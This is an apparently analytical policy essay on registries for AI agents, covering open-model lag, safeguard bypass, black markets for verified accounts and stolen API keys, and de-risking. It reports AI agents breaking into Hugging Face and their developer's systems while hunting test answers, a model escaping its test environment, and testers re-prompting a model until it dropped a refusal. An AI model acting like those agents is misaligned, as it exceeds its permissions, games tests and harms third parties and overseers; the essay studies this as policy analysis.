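Some of the shorter estimates may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. This may be because developers tune their models to the public tests. Even by the longest of these estimates, a fraudster who uses an open model to avoid registration gives up less than a year of progress.

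### What this means for m

Weaker models lower m, the relative harm of a displaced use. But a lag of a few months should make little difference to ordinary fraud, since an agent doesn't need the latest model to fill in a checkout form with a stolen card number. Mozilla finds that both open-weight and closed models can handle tasks of up to about eight hours. The lag matters more for breaking into well-defended systems, where a few months of progress can determine whether an attack works.

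Open-weight and closed models differ more in their safeguards than in their capabilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques never worked against safeguarded Claude models. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. But AISI, which sells no models, had a similar experience with earlier open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI's testers asked again until it agreed.

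m is not necessarily very high. If hosted models refuse to help with a crime, the criminal has a reason to self-host even without a registry. A registry is more likely to push people toward self-hosting if hosted models were already carrying out their crimes, as with a fraudster whose orders look like ordinary shopping. Such a person would benefit mainly because no provider could close the account.

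Suppose that a provider closes a fraudster's account after 20 successful orders on average. A self-hosted agent attempts 40 before shops detect the fraud, but its weaker model fails on eight. The other 32 succeed, so m is 32/20, or 1.6. If half of all harm moved to self-hosted agents, the rule would have to cut the other half by 60% to keep total harm from rising. These numbers are invented, but they show that a registry can increase harm even without a large difference between open and closed models.

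The lag also limits how long a registry can confine a new capability to registered agents. If only closed models can do something harmful today, providers can tie its use to a verified principal for perhaps three to ten months. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. That time is useful for fixing software flaws, but it doesn't help much against fraud that older models already make possible.

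### Would a ban reach only the law-abiding?

Critics of restrictions on open-weight models often argue that criminals would download the models anyway. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, compares this argument to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, "only outlaws will have guns". MacCarthy thinks a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but wants the government to review them as it reviews closed models and ban any that fail.

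MacCarthy replies that the slogan would rule out almost any law. Governments ban child sexual abuse material and copyright infringement although some people ignore the bans. A criminal would also have to get the weights from a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all these companies. A banned model would end up on the dark web alongside stolen credit cards, where ordinary businesses would not want to look for it.

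This is a good answer to the claim that a ban would achieve nothing. It is less convincing as a prediction about harm, because enforcement works better in some of MacCarthy's examples than in others. Copyright law has never stopped people from sharing films online. MacCarthy says gun bans have greatly improved public safety, but the American evidence on registration, a much weaker measure, is inconclusive. Police enforcing a gun ban can also shrink the stock of guns over time by seizing them, whereas seizing one copy of a model leaves all the others.

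The two kinds of company that MacCarthy wants to enlist would not be equally effective. Hugging Face can remove a model, but that only stops later downloads, and people who expect a ban can save a copy first. Cloud companies can refuse to run the model for as long as the ban lasts if they can recognise it, but someone who has altered the weights may be able to disguise the model.

MacCarthy correctly argues that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers. But a company that offers fine-tuning can watch for this and close the account, which nobody can do when someone fine-tunes a downloaded model at home.

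MacCarthy accepts that a US ban could not easily reach servers and companies abroad, and proposes cooperation with China, home to the developers of several leading open-weight models. Until the two countries cooperate, a fraudster can rent a foreign server as easily as an American one. A ban would therefore do more to keep risky models from careless businesses and amateurs than from professional criminals, though the criminals would still have to pay more for an unfamiliar foreign host.

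Such a ban does not seem close. Mozilla says Washington debated one in 2026 and decided against it. The US government's voluntary safety review leaves out open models altogether, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Agents without a principal

Dean Ball, who works on AI policy, argued in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in September 2026 that "self-sovereign" agents are inevitable. These agents would pay for their own computing power, copy themselves between cloud companies and have no owner who could switch them off. Some might escape from a laboratory, and people might release others deliberately. Ball reports meeting people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to do so.

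Ball thinks banning all of these agents would make matters worse. Computing power costs money, so an agent that can't earn it lawfully has a reason to steal. Ball compares such a ban to the war on drugs and proposes persistent identifiers instead. Most agents would be tied to a human user, but an agent without one could also register and do lawful work. If it committed crimes, legitimate businesses would refuse it and the authorities would freeze its assets. People could still post anonymously on social media but not rent large amounts of computing power anonymously.

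The prediction that such agents will exist is plausible, because it takes only one person to release them. But a rule should depend on how many there are and how much harm they do, and Ball is openly unsure about both. Running costs could keep the number small, because an agent that earns too little to pay for its server will stop running unless it finds more money.

Ball's account of the labour market also weakens the case for legal work as an alternative to crime. Ball expects so many agents to compete for online jobs that pay falls to "subsistence", barely enough to cover computing costs, and says crime sometimes has high margins. If so, a registered agent would still have an incentive to commit crimes. Registration would help only if the risk of losing its lawful income and assets outweighed what it could steal, and at subsistence pay it would have little of either.

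If an agent has no principal, identifying it still leaves a fraud victim with nobody to sue, except perhaps the agent itself, if it has assets. An authority could revoke the agent's registration, but a fresh copy might apply for a new one. Ball suggests tying identity to the model family, so that serious crimes by some agents could get all self-sovereign agents built on that model blacklisted. This would make copying less useful, but it would also punish innocent agents and might push them towards crime in the way Ball fears. Authorities might also be unable to tell which family a heavily altered copy of an open-weight model belongs to.

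Ball and MacCarthy disagree less than they seem to. Neither wants to ban open-weight models in general, and both would enlist cloud companies. Ball's scheme is close to a default-deny rule because it would require identification in many cases and shut blacklisted agents out of the legitimate economy. The main difference is that an agent could register without a human or company behind it. That exception could be risky, because a principal who wanted to hide might present an agent as self-sovereign. A registry would have to find out whether anyone was instructing the agent or taking its earnings. Banks already face the same problem in identifying beneficial owners, and they handle it badly.

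### Where misuse happens

If most criminals use agents through accounts with AI companies, a registry could reach them through those companies. If most run their own models, it would have to rely on cloud companies, payment firms and shops. It is unclear which is more common, and threat reports from AI companies can't settle the question because each company sees only the activity on its own service.

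Suppose criminals commit 1,000 frauds through hosted models and another 1,000 through self-hosted ones. AI companies detect 20% of the first group, while investigators identify the model in 2% of the second. The public record then contains 200 hosted cases and 20 self-hosted ones. A reader would think 91% of the frauds came through hosted models, when only half did.

The most prominent incidents of 2026 involved closed models, as MacCarthy notes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. But these were accidents at companies testing their own models, so they reveal very little about which models criminals use. MacCarthy also mentions that the open-weight Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment, though it did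 not break into anyone else's systems.

Some signs suggest that open-weight models could account for a growing share of serious misuse. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Criminals could do the same, though the finding doesn't show that they are. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the danger from open models because of a wave of critical software flaws disclosed the same month. These disclosures are also an ambiguous sign, because defenders use AI to find flaws too, and reporting a flaw lets others start to fix it.

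### What registration would have changed at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face breach shows that registration would not always prevent harm, even when the principal is known. OpenAI's agents broke in while looking for answers to a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI was a large, identifiable company with a great deal to lose, and it had not told them to do this.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it could not tell whether the attacker had used a hosted or an open-weight model. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July. OpenAI traced it to the breach the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

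If the agents' traffic had carried a registered identifier, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI about a week earlier. That might have helped, because the agents spent 13 to 19 July breaking into OpenAI's own systems. More than 1,200 agents used the message board where they coordinated the attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, but a single identifier for OpenAI would have been enough for Hugging Face to know whom to call.

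Even this benefit depends on the agents showing the identifier. They got into Hugging Face with login details that other people had accidentally exposed online, so the site had no reason to ask for a registration, nor the agents to offer one. OpenAI could have attached an identifier to everything leaving its network, but the agents had also taken over an application on another company's cloud service, and traffic from there would not have carried it.

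The breach could have been harder to stop. As Hyperdimensional points out, the models' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, so somebody could always have switched them off. If a criminal had been running a downloaded model on rented servers in several countries, Hugging Face might never have found out who was responsible.

An open-weight model also helped with the defence. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Clem Delangue, the company's head, says systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as attackers can.

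Both could be right, since Hugging Face has far more expertise than most hospitals. For a registry, it matters whether a rule bans a model or identifies the person who runs it. A ban on GLM-5.2 would have taken a tool away from Hugging Face during an emergency. A rule requiring cloud companies to verify their customers would have placed almost no burden on Hugging Face, provided it could register before the emergency began.

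## The market in bought, borrowed and stolen identities

A fraudster who wants to keep ordering cameras from ordinary shops can use someone else's registration instead of running an unregistered agent. If shops may serve unregistered agents, as under Estonia's voluntary code, nobody has much reason to pay for a registration. A default-deny rule gives registrations a resale price, because shops that obey the rule will refuse unregistered agents. A fraudster will pay up to what that access earns, but competition between sellers should push the price down towards the sellers' cost of getting a registration.

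Verified status already sells as a separate product. For example, DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a TikTok account wholesaler that lists accounts verified through China's real-name check as their own type.

Who gets the blame after a fraud depends on how the fraudster got the identity:

| Identity | Name on the record | What that person knew | Who gets the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Nobody real | – | Perhaps the registry that accepted it |
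| Stolen | A victim of theft | Nothing | The victim, until they can prove the theft |
| Bought | A straw registrant | That someone else would use it, but perhaps not for what | The registrant, who may not know the buyer's name |
| Borrowed | A friend, relative or employer | Who was using it | The lender, who can usually name the borrower |

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues warn that people wrongly accused because of a misused ID may lack the resources or expertise to defend themselves. They recommend that investigators never treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

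### What a fake account costs

The best price data come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the cost of getting a fake account past a phone check. Many platforms text new users a code to confirm that they have a phone. Vendors with large stocks of SIM cards and virtual numbers sell access to these codes.

COTSI's *Methodology* explains that the researchers identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and chose a handful of the largest that published their prices and stock. A script collects the data, and the index averages the prices, giving more weight to those at which more verifications are for sale. The index covers more than 500 platforms, including OpenAI, in almost every country.

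In December 2025, the team published an analysis in *Science* of data from the year to July 2025. The average price of a verification was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. WhatsApp was among the most expensive platforms at $1.02, while Amazon cost $0.12 and Shopify $0.08.

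These are advertised prices, and some of the goods don't work. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big vendor and over 90% of the time with another. If both charged $0.26 and kept the money after a failure, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first vendor and less than $0.29 from the second.

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules, and argue that regulating SIM cards could discourage online manipulation. This is plausible, but a comparison between countries can't show that the rules caused the prices. A country's wealth may also affect prices. *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (2020) found that stolen user profiles on one criminal market tended to cost more if they came from richer countries, with a correlation of 0.4. But wealth can't be the whole explanation,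 since American and British verifications are cheap.

Malaysiakini's *'Verifying' fake accounts via SMS cheaper than your coffee* (2025) provides evidence both for and against the idea that strict SIM registration makes fake accounts more expensive to verify. Türkiye has cheap SIM cards but strict registration, and verifications there are expensive, which fits the researchers' explanation. Malaysia also requires proof of identity and has limited people to five prepaid cards since 2017, yet a verification there cost only $0.40 on average in December 2025. How strictly a country enforces its rules may matter more than whether it has them.

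Prices also depend on demand. In the 30 days before national elections, they rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link with elections for Facebook or Instagram. They suggest that influence campaigns need local numbers on messaging apps, where other users can see the number, but can use Facebook accounts from any country. Similarly, if shops can't see where an agent is registered, fraudsters will buy registrations wherever they are cheapest.

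Changes in the law would be a better test. After Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, vendors stopped offering Russian verifications, but vendors based in Russia kept selling verifications from other countries. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, and researchers could compare how prices and stock change in Britain after it takes effect with how they change over the same period in countries whose laws stayed the same.

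### Resold AI accounts and stolen keys

An agent registry would probably ask for more than a phone number, so Anthropic's ID checks are a closer precedent. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had decided to ask some Claude users for government ID and, in some cases, a selfie.

*Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) reports that by November the Hong Kong outlet HK01 had found advertisements for Claude accounts registered to Indonesians. The accounts cost 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $330) depending on the subscription, so only part of the price paid for the identity. The sellers didn't promise that the accounts would stay open. *Код вне доступа* (Белый, 2026) reports that Russians are overpaying for Claude accounts that may not work.

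Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, so many of the buyers there probably just want to use Claude, but their money still supports a trade that fraudsters can use. These advertisements show that the market survived identity checks, but the checks may not have created it, because the regional restrictions also create demand.

Sellers seem to be looking for real people to pass the checks. Somebody claimed in a viral post to have ridden a motorcycle 1,500 kilometres from Bali to Sumatra, paying villagers cash to verify accounts. Bhyllabus l'énigme's blog post *Promo Saham Gratis dan Jasa KYC Claude* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor the police had confirmed the story. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) describes a similar trade in Russia that uses the documents of people from other former Soviet countries, but its source is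 a Telegram channel.

AI-made identity documents seem to be less popular. Antipov reports that users of Chinese forums complain about the documents' quality and worry that the sites producing them collect customers' photos. Persona, which runs Claude's identity checks, examined more than 27 million selfies that its clients' checks had rejected as fraudulent in the first half of 2026. It found that 76.5% of attempts to fool the system involved no AI-generated images. But the sample excludes fakes that passed, so AI-made images could be more common among successful frauds.

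Some customers never get their own account. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes resellers in Beijing who forward customers' requests to Claude and ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad. The AI company sees one account holder instead of many users. If a registered principal rented out an agent this way, the registry would show only the principal.

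Criminals also steal access keys, the codes that let software use an AI account and charge its owner. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that hackers sold "unlimited" AI access for $60. The stolen keys were used for half a million requests in eight hours, and the victim was billed nearly $1 million. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool, sold in criminal forums, that also runs on stolen keys. An investigator who traced one of the tool's attacks through the AI account would first find the owner of the stolen key.

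### When buying an identity pays

Buying an identity is profitable if the fraudster expects to earn more than its price before the registry revokes it. Suppose an identity costs $5, about the price of a phone verification in Japan, and each attempted fraud earns $0.10 on average. If the fraudster makes 200 attempts before revocation, the identity earns $20, for a profit of $15. If revocation comes after 40 attempts, it earns only $4, and the fraudster loses $1 on it and on each replacement revoked as early.

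The fraudster breaks even at 50 attempts. Doubling the price to $10 would raise that to 100, so halving the number of attempts before revocation deters fraud as much as doubling the price.

The same calculation shows how many attempts the authorities have to catch. If each attempt has the same chance q of triggering revocation, an identity lasts 1/q attempts on average and earns $0.10/q. Buying it stops paying once q exceeds $0.10 divided by the price:

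| Price of identity | Attempts needed to break even | Share of attempts that must trigger revocation |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 1 | 100% |
| $5 | 50 | 2% |
| $50 | 500 | 0.2% |

At British phone-verification prices, this fraud would stay profitable even if the authorities caught almost every attempt. If each identity cost $50, catching a very small share of attempts would be enough to make it unprofitable. But the share they need to catch also depends on what the fraud earns. If each attempt earned $10, they would have to catch one in five, even with identities at $50.

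Social media companies have been slow to remove fake accounts. In an early test, NATO StratCom COE, a research centre linked to the alliance, bought fake comments, likes and followers for €300, and four in five were still online four weeks later. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found that platforms had acted on only 19.7% of the fraudulent accounts it identified. Shops that lose goods to fraud should be quicker to complain, but the registry would still have to act on their complaints.

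Faster revocation can put more people's names on fraudulent registrations if the fraud remains profitable. Suppose each attempt earns $0.20 instead of $0.10. Revocation after 40 attempts then still leaves a profit of $3 per identity, so the fraudster continues, but now needs 250 identities to make 10,000 attempts, compared with 50 when each identity lasted for 200 attempts.

Something similar may be happening with Claude. Ведомости's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) reports that middlemen constantly look for replacements for blocked accounts, and estimates that buyers of grey-market access have brought Anthropic up to $2.3 billion. A company can therefore earn a lot from customers its own rules exclude. A registry that charged for each registration would have a similar conflict of interest.

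### What is different about agents

Agents can make many attempts before anyone notices. A hundred copies of an agent, each placing one order a minute, would make 200 attempts in two minutes. If revocation takes a day, the registry could limit each new registration to two orders an hour, which would keep the total at 48, just below the break-even point. But shops would have to report every order to the registry, and honest newcomers would face the same limit.

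Copies of an agent can also share the cost of an identity. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that make each account costly by requiring something like a phone number, even though one number can support several accounts. Using prices from 2013–14 and assuming five accounts per number, the paper calculates that a defender who priced each account separately would overestimate an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. If one $5 registration covered 1,000 copies of an agent, each copy would cost a fraudster half a cent, but one revocation could stop all 1,000.

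An attacker can hijack a registered agent instead of buying an identity. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) warns that attackers could manipulate an agent into acting for them, such as by transferring money. The agent's registration would still be valid, and shops would trust the agent because of its owner's good record. Revoking the registration would stop the attacker but also cut off the owner.

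A good record can be worth a lot by itself. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 25,404 social media accounts listed on one marketplace for a total of $366.7 million, an average of about $14,400. The accounts probably sold for much less, since the 1,590 sales with a disclosed price averaged about $730.

It could also be easier to recruit straw registrants for agents than straw buyers for guns, because the registrants wouldn't have to visit a shop. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who used an online task platform to get 2,290 YouTube accounts from real people for $251.90, or about 11 cents each. Software that looks for many accounts created by the same person would have missed them. People would presumably want more money to show a passport and scan their face, but the price might still be low in poor countries.

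### Remedies and their costs

Limiting registrations per person forces a fraud ring to find more people. Maleki and colleagues calculate that a limit of three accounts per phone number would raise an attacker's cost for 60 accounts from $5.38 to $8.74, without affecting someone who needs only one account. Raising the price of the single-use codes that honest people buy would not increase this attacker's costs.

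The limit has to apply across all registries. Malaysia planned to allow its citizens two prepaid SIM cards per operator, but Malaysiakini points out that each person could still have 24 because there were 12 operators. Competing agent registries would therefore need a shared list of who had registered what, which would weaken privacy. A limit would also hurt businesses that need hundreds of agents, unless it applied to principals and let each principal run any number of agents.

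Strong authentication, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, makes stolen credentials less useful. Cybernetica has warned about weak authentication in Estonia's plan. Experts interviewed for a report published by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, say that strong authentication can dramatically reduce unauthorised access but may inconvenience legitimate users. The inconvenience could be considerable with agents, because a principal who has to approve every purchase may save little effort by using one. Shops could limit this by asking for approval only above a certain amount.

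Authentication does little against a straw registrant, who can pass the check and then hand over the agent. Repeating the face scan every month would make the sale harder, because the buyer would have to keep finding and paying the same person, but it could also lock out more honest users. Some Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, say they lost their Claude accounts after identity checks, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

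Making registrants liable for what happens under their names should discourage them from selling their registrations. Someone who receives $10 for a registration but faces a 2% chance of a $1,000 penalty loses $10 on average. Liability deters sales only if the registrant understands the risk and has money that a court can seize, so recruiters will look for people who don't.

Liability would also fall on victims of theft unless the law exempted them. An exemption for anyone who promptly reports a theft would be fair, but a straw registrant, like a straw purchaser of guns, could sell the registration and then report it stolen. Records of face scans would help expose that lie, but they would also make a real victim harder to believe if a thief had fooled the scanner.

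## Who is shut out, and where they go

Stricter identity checks make stolen and borrowed registrations less useful, but they also keep out honest people. Some lack something the registry demands, such as a passport or a permanent address. Others find that registering costs more than their agent is worth. Like fraudsters, both groups can give up, use somebody else's registration or go where nobody checks.

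### Missing documents and fixed costs

The World Bank estimated in the early 2020s that roughly 850 million people had no official identification. Few of them are likely to use AI agents yet, but many people without ID do use phones. GSMA warns that SIM registration can cut off refugees and other vulnerable people who lack the required ID. It advises governments to consider how many people have ID, and when any national identity scheme will reach the rest, before finalizing their plans.

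The mass disconnections in Nigeria and Niger don't show how many people lost their phones for lack of documents, because some owners had ID but missed the deadline and others lost only a spare card. The fall in rural businesses in Niger is better evidence of harm, because losing a spare card would not have closed a business.

Exclusion from one register can also lead to exclusion from another. In Pakistan, customers could open a mobile payment account with a verified SIM card, so people without the right papers missed out on both. If an agent registry accepted only a bank account as proof of identity, it would shut out the people who don't have one, about 1.4 billion according to FATF (2025).

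For most people in rich countries, cost is a likelier obstacle than documents. Suppose that everyone who provides agents has to spend $20,000 a year on registration, record-keeping and security, plus $0.50 to verify each user:

| Provider | Users | Fixed cost per user | Total cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | 10,000,000 | $0.002 | About $0.50 |
| Small firm | 200 | $100 | $100.50 |
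| Hobbyist | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000.50 |

If both companies charge $60 a year, the rule barely affects the large one, while the small one loses $40.50 per user. Free identity checks would save the small company only 50 cents per user. Cutting the fixed cost to $500 would reduce its total compliance cost to $3 per user.

### How banks drop small customers

Banking has the best evidence on de-risking. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), asks banks how many customers they have dropped mainly because of financial crime. The number rose from 45,091 in 2016–17 to 453,230 in 2024–25, according to the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026). But the totals include people who committed crimes such as benefits fraud, and some of the tenfold rise may reflect more crime or better detection.

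The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) describes some of the honest customers who are shut out. Charities struggled to answer banks' questions and to fit roles such as treasurer into the application forms. Banks refused some people with learning disabilities because they assumed these customers needed someone with power of attorney. Other people had no utility bill to prove their address. Some banks turned away whole groups because of the cost of extra checks. Nobody knows how common each problem was, partly because many banks gave "other" as the reason for a large number of decisions.

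In the United States, money-transfer firms and charities that send funds to high-risk countries reported closed accounts and delayed or refused transfers, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2021). ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering professionals, describes a charity that could not send immediate relief to the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar.

Migrants often send wages home through money-transfer firms, which need bank accounts themselves. The World Bank's *Report on the G20 Survey on De-risking Activities in the Remittance Market* (2015) covers 82 of these firms. Of these, 28% had lost access to banking, and 45% said that local businesses handling their transfers had lost it. 78% had no record of penalties under money-laundering rules, and neither the firms nor the banks listed violations of these rules among the five main reasons for closing accounts.

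The first reason on the list was profitability, which the US Treasury's *FACT SHEET* (2023) also calls the primary factor. The law firm Davis Polk objects that the Treasury plays down the government's own part in the closures. These explanations overlap because checks cost money. A bank will want to keep an account that earns it $300 a year and costs $100 to check. If a new rule raises that cost to $400, the bank can close the account and truthfully report that it was unprofitable.

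Banks may also distrust a government's assurance that a customer is safe. In the World Bank survey, 85% of governments thought that banks could rely on official supervision of money-transfer firms, but only 48% of banks agreed. Just 13 governments and 25 banks took part, so these percentages are only suggestive. Shops could similarly distrust a cheap, simplified registration for agents, especially if they have to pay for any fraud.

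### Who would struggle to register an agent

Under the U.S. Senate discussion draft of S. 5051, someone who writes a program to reorder their own groceries from a large platform would count as a provider. They would have to register, keep records, protect the data, and take as much care as a prudent person would. Nobody could waive these duties, not even hobbyists who owe them only to themselves.

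In practice, the burden on a hobbyist may be light. The FTC could accept a self-declaration. Under the draft, it would also count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine, so a hobbyist whose mistake affects only themselves would face one violation, rather than the million a large company could face for the same mistake.

Small firms may have more trouble, because the fines would grow with the number of users but much of the cost of compliance would not. A provider with a certificate from a recognised body would get the benefit of the doubt on compliance, and a large company can afford certification more easily. The draft also forbids providers to use customers' data for advertising, which Davis Wright Tremaine expects to push them towards subscriptions and other fees. A large company could still subsidise a free agent from its other businesses, which a small firm usually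 can't do.

The draft covers any entity that "operates or offers" an agent, but it is unclear whether that includes a volunteer who publishes open-source code for free. If the volunteer is not a provider, each person who downloads the code and runs it for themselves has to register instead, including many who have never heard of the FTC.

Estonia has the opposite gap, because its agent code leaves out companies for now. The government will see how the code works for individuals before taking further steps, according to Daily Baltic. In *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, published in June 2026, the government had promised identities for companies' agents too. It said these identities would let agents have limited powers, so people and organisations would no longer have to give them access to everything. A small firm that can't get a code may therefore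 keep giving its agents full access, which is riskier.

As long as the code is voluntary, leaving companies out does little damage. If shops had to refuse agents without a code, they would have to turn away every Estonian company's agent from the first day. A government that starts with a narrow pilot should therefore open the registry to everyone before it requires shops to refuse any agents.

Some research, such as Chen, Chen and Karray's test of how websites treat declared agents, depends on agents that don't identify themselves. A strict default-deny rule could prevent that kind of test unless researchers were exempt. But if they were, a fraudster caught with an unregistered agent might claim to be doing research.

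Some people need anonymity for their safety, such as someone using an agent to look for housing away from a violent partner. CyberScoop reports that Warner's bill would require providers to link each agent to its operator's identity. The camera shop might never see the name, but it would be in the provider's records, where an employee or a hacker could find it. The person in danger can't tell whether those records will leak, and may decide not to register even if the risk is small.

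### The withdrawal of user-made agents in China

In early July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would shut down the customised agents in their AI apps, Doubao and Qwen. Users could turn the chatbots into named tutors, assistants or companions. Most of these agents probably talked with users more than they bought or sent things, so they only partly fit the definition of an AI agent used for registries.

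Chen (2026) reports in *Are we human?* that new Chinese rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July, the main shutdown date. The rules cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction and exempt workplace assistants, study tools and customer service bots that don't offer it. Even so, the companies withdrew the whole function instead of keeping the tutors and assistants that the rules might have allowed.

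This looks like de-risking, but the cause is not established. ByteDance cited "product function adjustments". *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes an analyst, Liu Dingding, who thinks the companies may have wanted both to comply with the rules and to spend less on a product with limited commercial value. The rules require companies to verify minors' identities, review content and prevent addiction, which would make a weak product less profitable. Both motives could therefore have contributed, as in banking.

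Other platforms removed agents selectively. Ma and Zhang report that Shanghai's internet regulator announced the removal of more than 14,000 non-compliant agents in June, and that the AI company MiniMax was removing some that helped with sports gambling. Platforms could evidently check agents one by one, though ByteDance and Alibaba may have been unwilling to pay for it.

Some users objected to losing long-standing companions. It is unclear where these users went. If they moved to smaller apps or ran open-weight models at home, the rules may have reduced risky conversations on the big platforms without reducing them overall. Researchers could look for a jump in downloads of rival apps around 15 July, but they would also have to find out how people used those apps.

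### How excluded users help fraudsters

Honest users who give up on agents lose the benefits of using them, but this does not help fraudsters. Those who move to an unregistered channel make the fraudsters there harder to find. For example, if 100 of 1,000 unregistered agents belong to fraudsters, an investigator who checks 200 at random should find about 20 of the 100. If the registry's paperwork pushes honest users to bring another 3,000 agents into the channel, the same 200 checks should find only about five.

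Excluded users can also pay for tools that fraudsters need. Suppose it costs $50,000 a year to keep updating an agent so that shops' bot detectors miss it. A hundred fraudsters who pay $200 each bring in only $20,000, so nobody maintains the tool. If 2,000 hobbyists also pay $20 each, the total reaches $60,000, which covers the cost.

Open-source developers are among the people best able to build an agent that passes for a human, and they tend to share what they build. A developer who can't afford to register may publish a workaround for other hobbyists, which a fraudster with no programming skill can also download. Under S. 5051, this could happen without anyone breaking the law, since hobbyists could avoid the paperwork by using browser agents, which the bill doesn't cover.

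The best evidence that excluded customers move elsewhere comes from the World Bank's survey. Of the money-transfer firms that had lost access to banking, 74% stayed in business by other means, such as sending money through another firm, carrying cash or using personal bank accounts. If all 82 firms surveyed answered the question, 74% is only about 17 of 23 firms. The survey is also more than ten years old and doesn't show whether money launderers benefited.

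Thomson Reuters reports that the US Treasury regards de-risking as a possible national security risk because it drives financial activity out of regulated channels. ACAMS Today warns that legitimate money can mix with criminal money in underground banking. These warnings are plausible and come from people who know the field, but neither source measures how much harder de-risking made investigations.

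The grey market in Claude accounts is a closer comparison for agents. Ordinary buyers there help fund the sellers, but nobody seems to have measured how many fraudsters use those sellers. So there is fairly good evidence that honest customers move, but little evidence that they help criminals by moving.

### Lighter checks and exemptions

Governments have tried to bring excluded people back by guaranteeing them a basic service. In Britain, nine banks and building societies must offer basic accounts with no fees and no overdraft. They can refuse an eligible customer for only a few reasons. People held 7.36 million of these accounts in June 2023.

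Banks limited this remedy by doing little to promote it. The FCA found that several did not make clear that basic accounts existed, and some did not tell applicants without standard ID that they could use other documents. An estimated 1.1 million British adults had no payment account in May 2022, though some didn't want one. Basic accounts are only for individuals, so they don't help charities, and banks can still refuse an applicant over financial crime concerns. The accounts probably help people with poor credit more than people who lack identity documents.

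Tiered identity checks deal with missing papers more directly. A customer who shows little or no ID gets a limited account and has to prove more to raise the limits. In February 2025 FATF changed its international standards to encourage simplified checks where the risk is low, and in June it issued guidance on financial inclusion. But a bank that fears a fine may still refuse the customer. Lawmakers could remove the same fear for shops by protecting them from liability when they accept a lightly checked agent within its limits.

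Low limits are easy to get around if one person can hold many registrations. If a tier required no documents and let each agent spend $50 a day, a fraudster with 1,000 registrations could spend $50,000 a day. A combined limit for each principal would prevent this, but the registry can't apply one without knowing who the principals are, and the tier exists for people who can't or won't prove their identity.

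A refundable deposit could replace some of the missing information. If each registration required $20, which the registry would keep if fraud were proven, a fraudster with 1,000 registrations would risk losing $20,000. Honest users would eventually get their money back, but $20 is a lot for someone in a poor country. The deposit also wouldn't deter a fraudster who expected to earn more than $20 from each registration.

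Exempting small operators is simpler but could leave out the people the rule is for. The exemption for light drones is fairly harmless, even though manufacturers design drones to come in just under the weight limit, because weight is a good guide to the damage a drone can do. The number of people who use an agent is a much worse guide to the damage it can do. A fraud ring that runs agents only for itself has a single user, so it would qualify for any exemption based on a small number of users.

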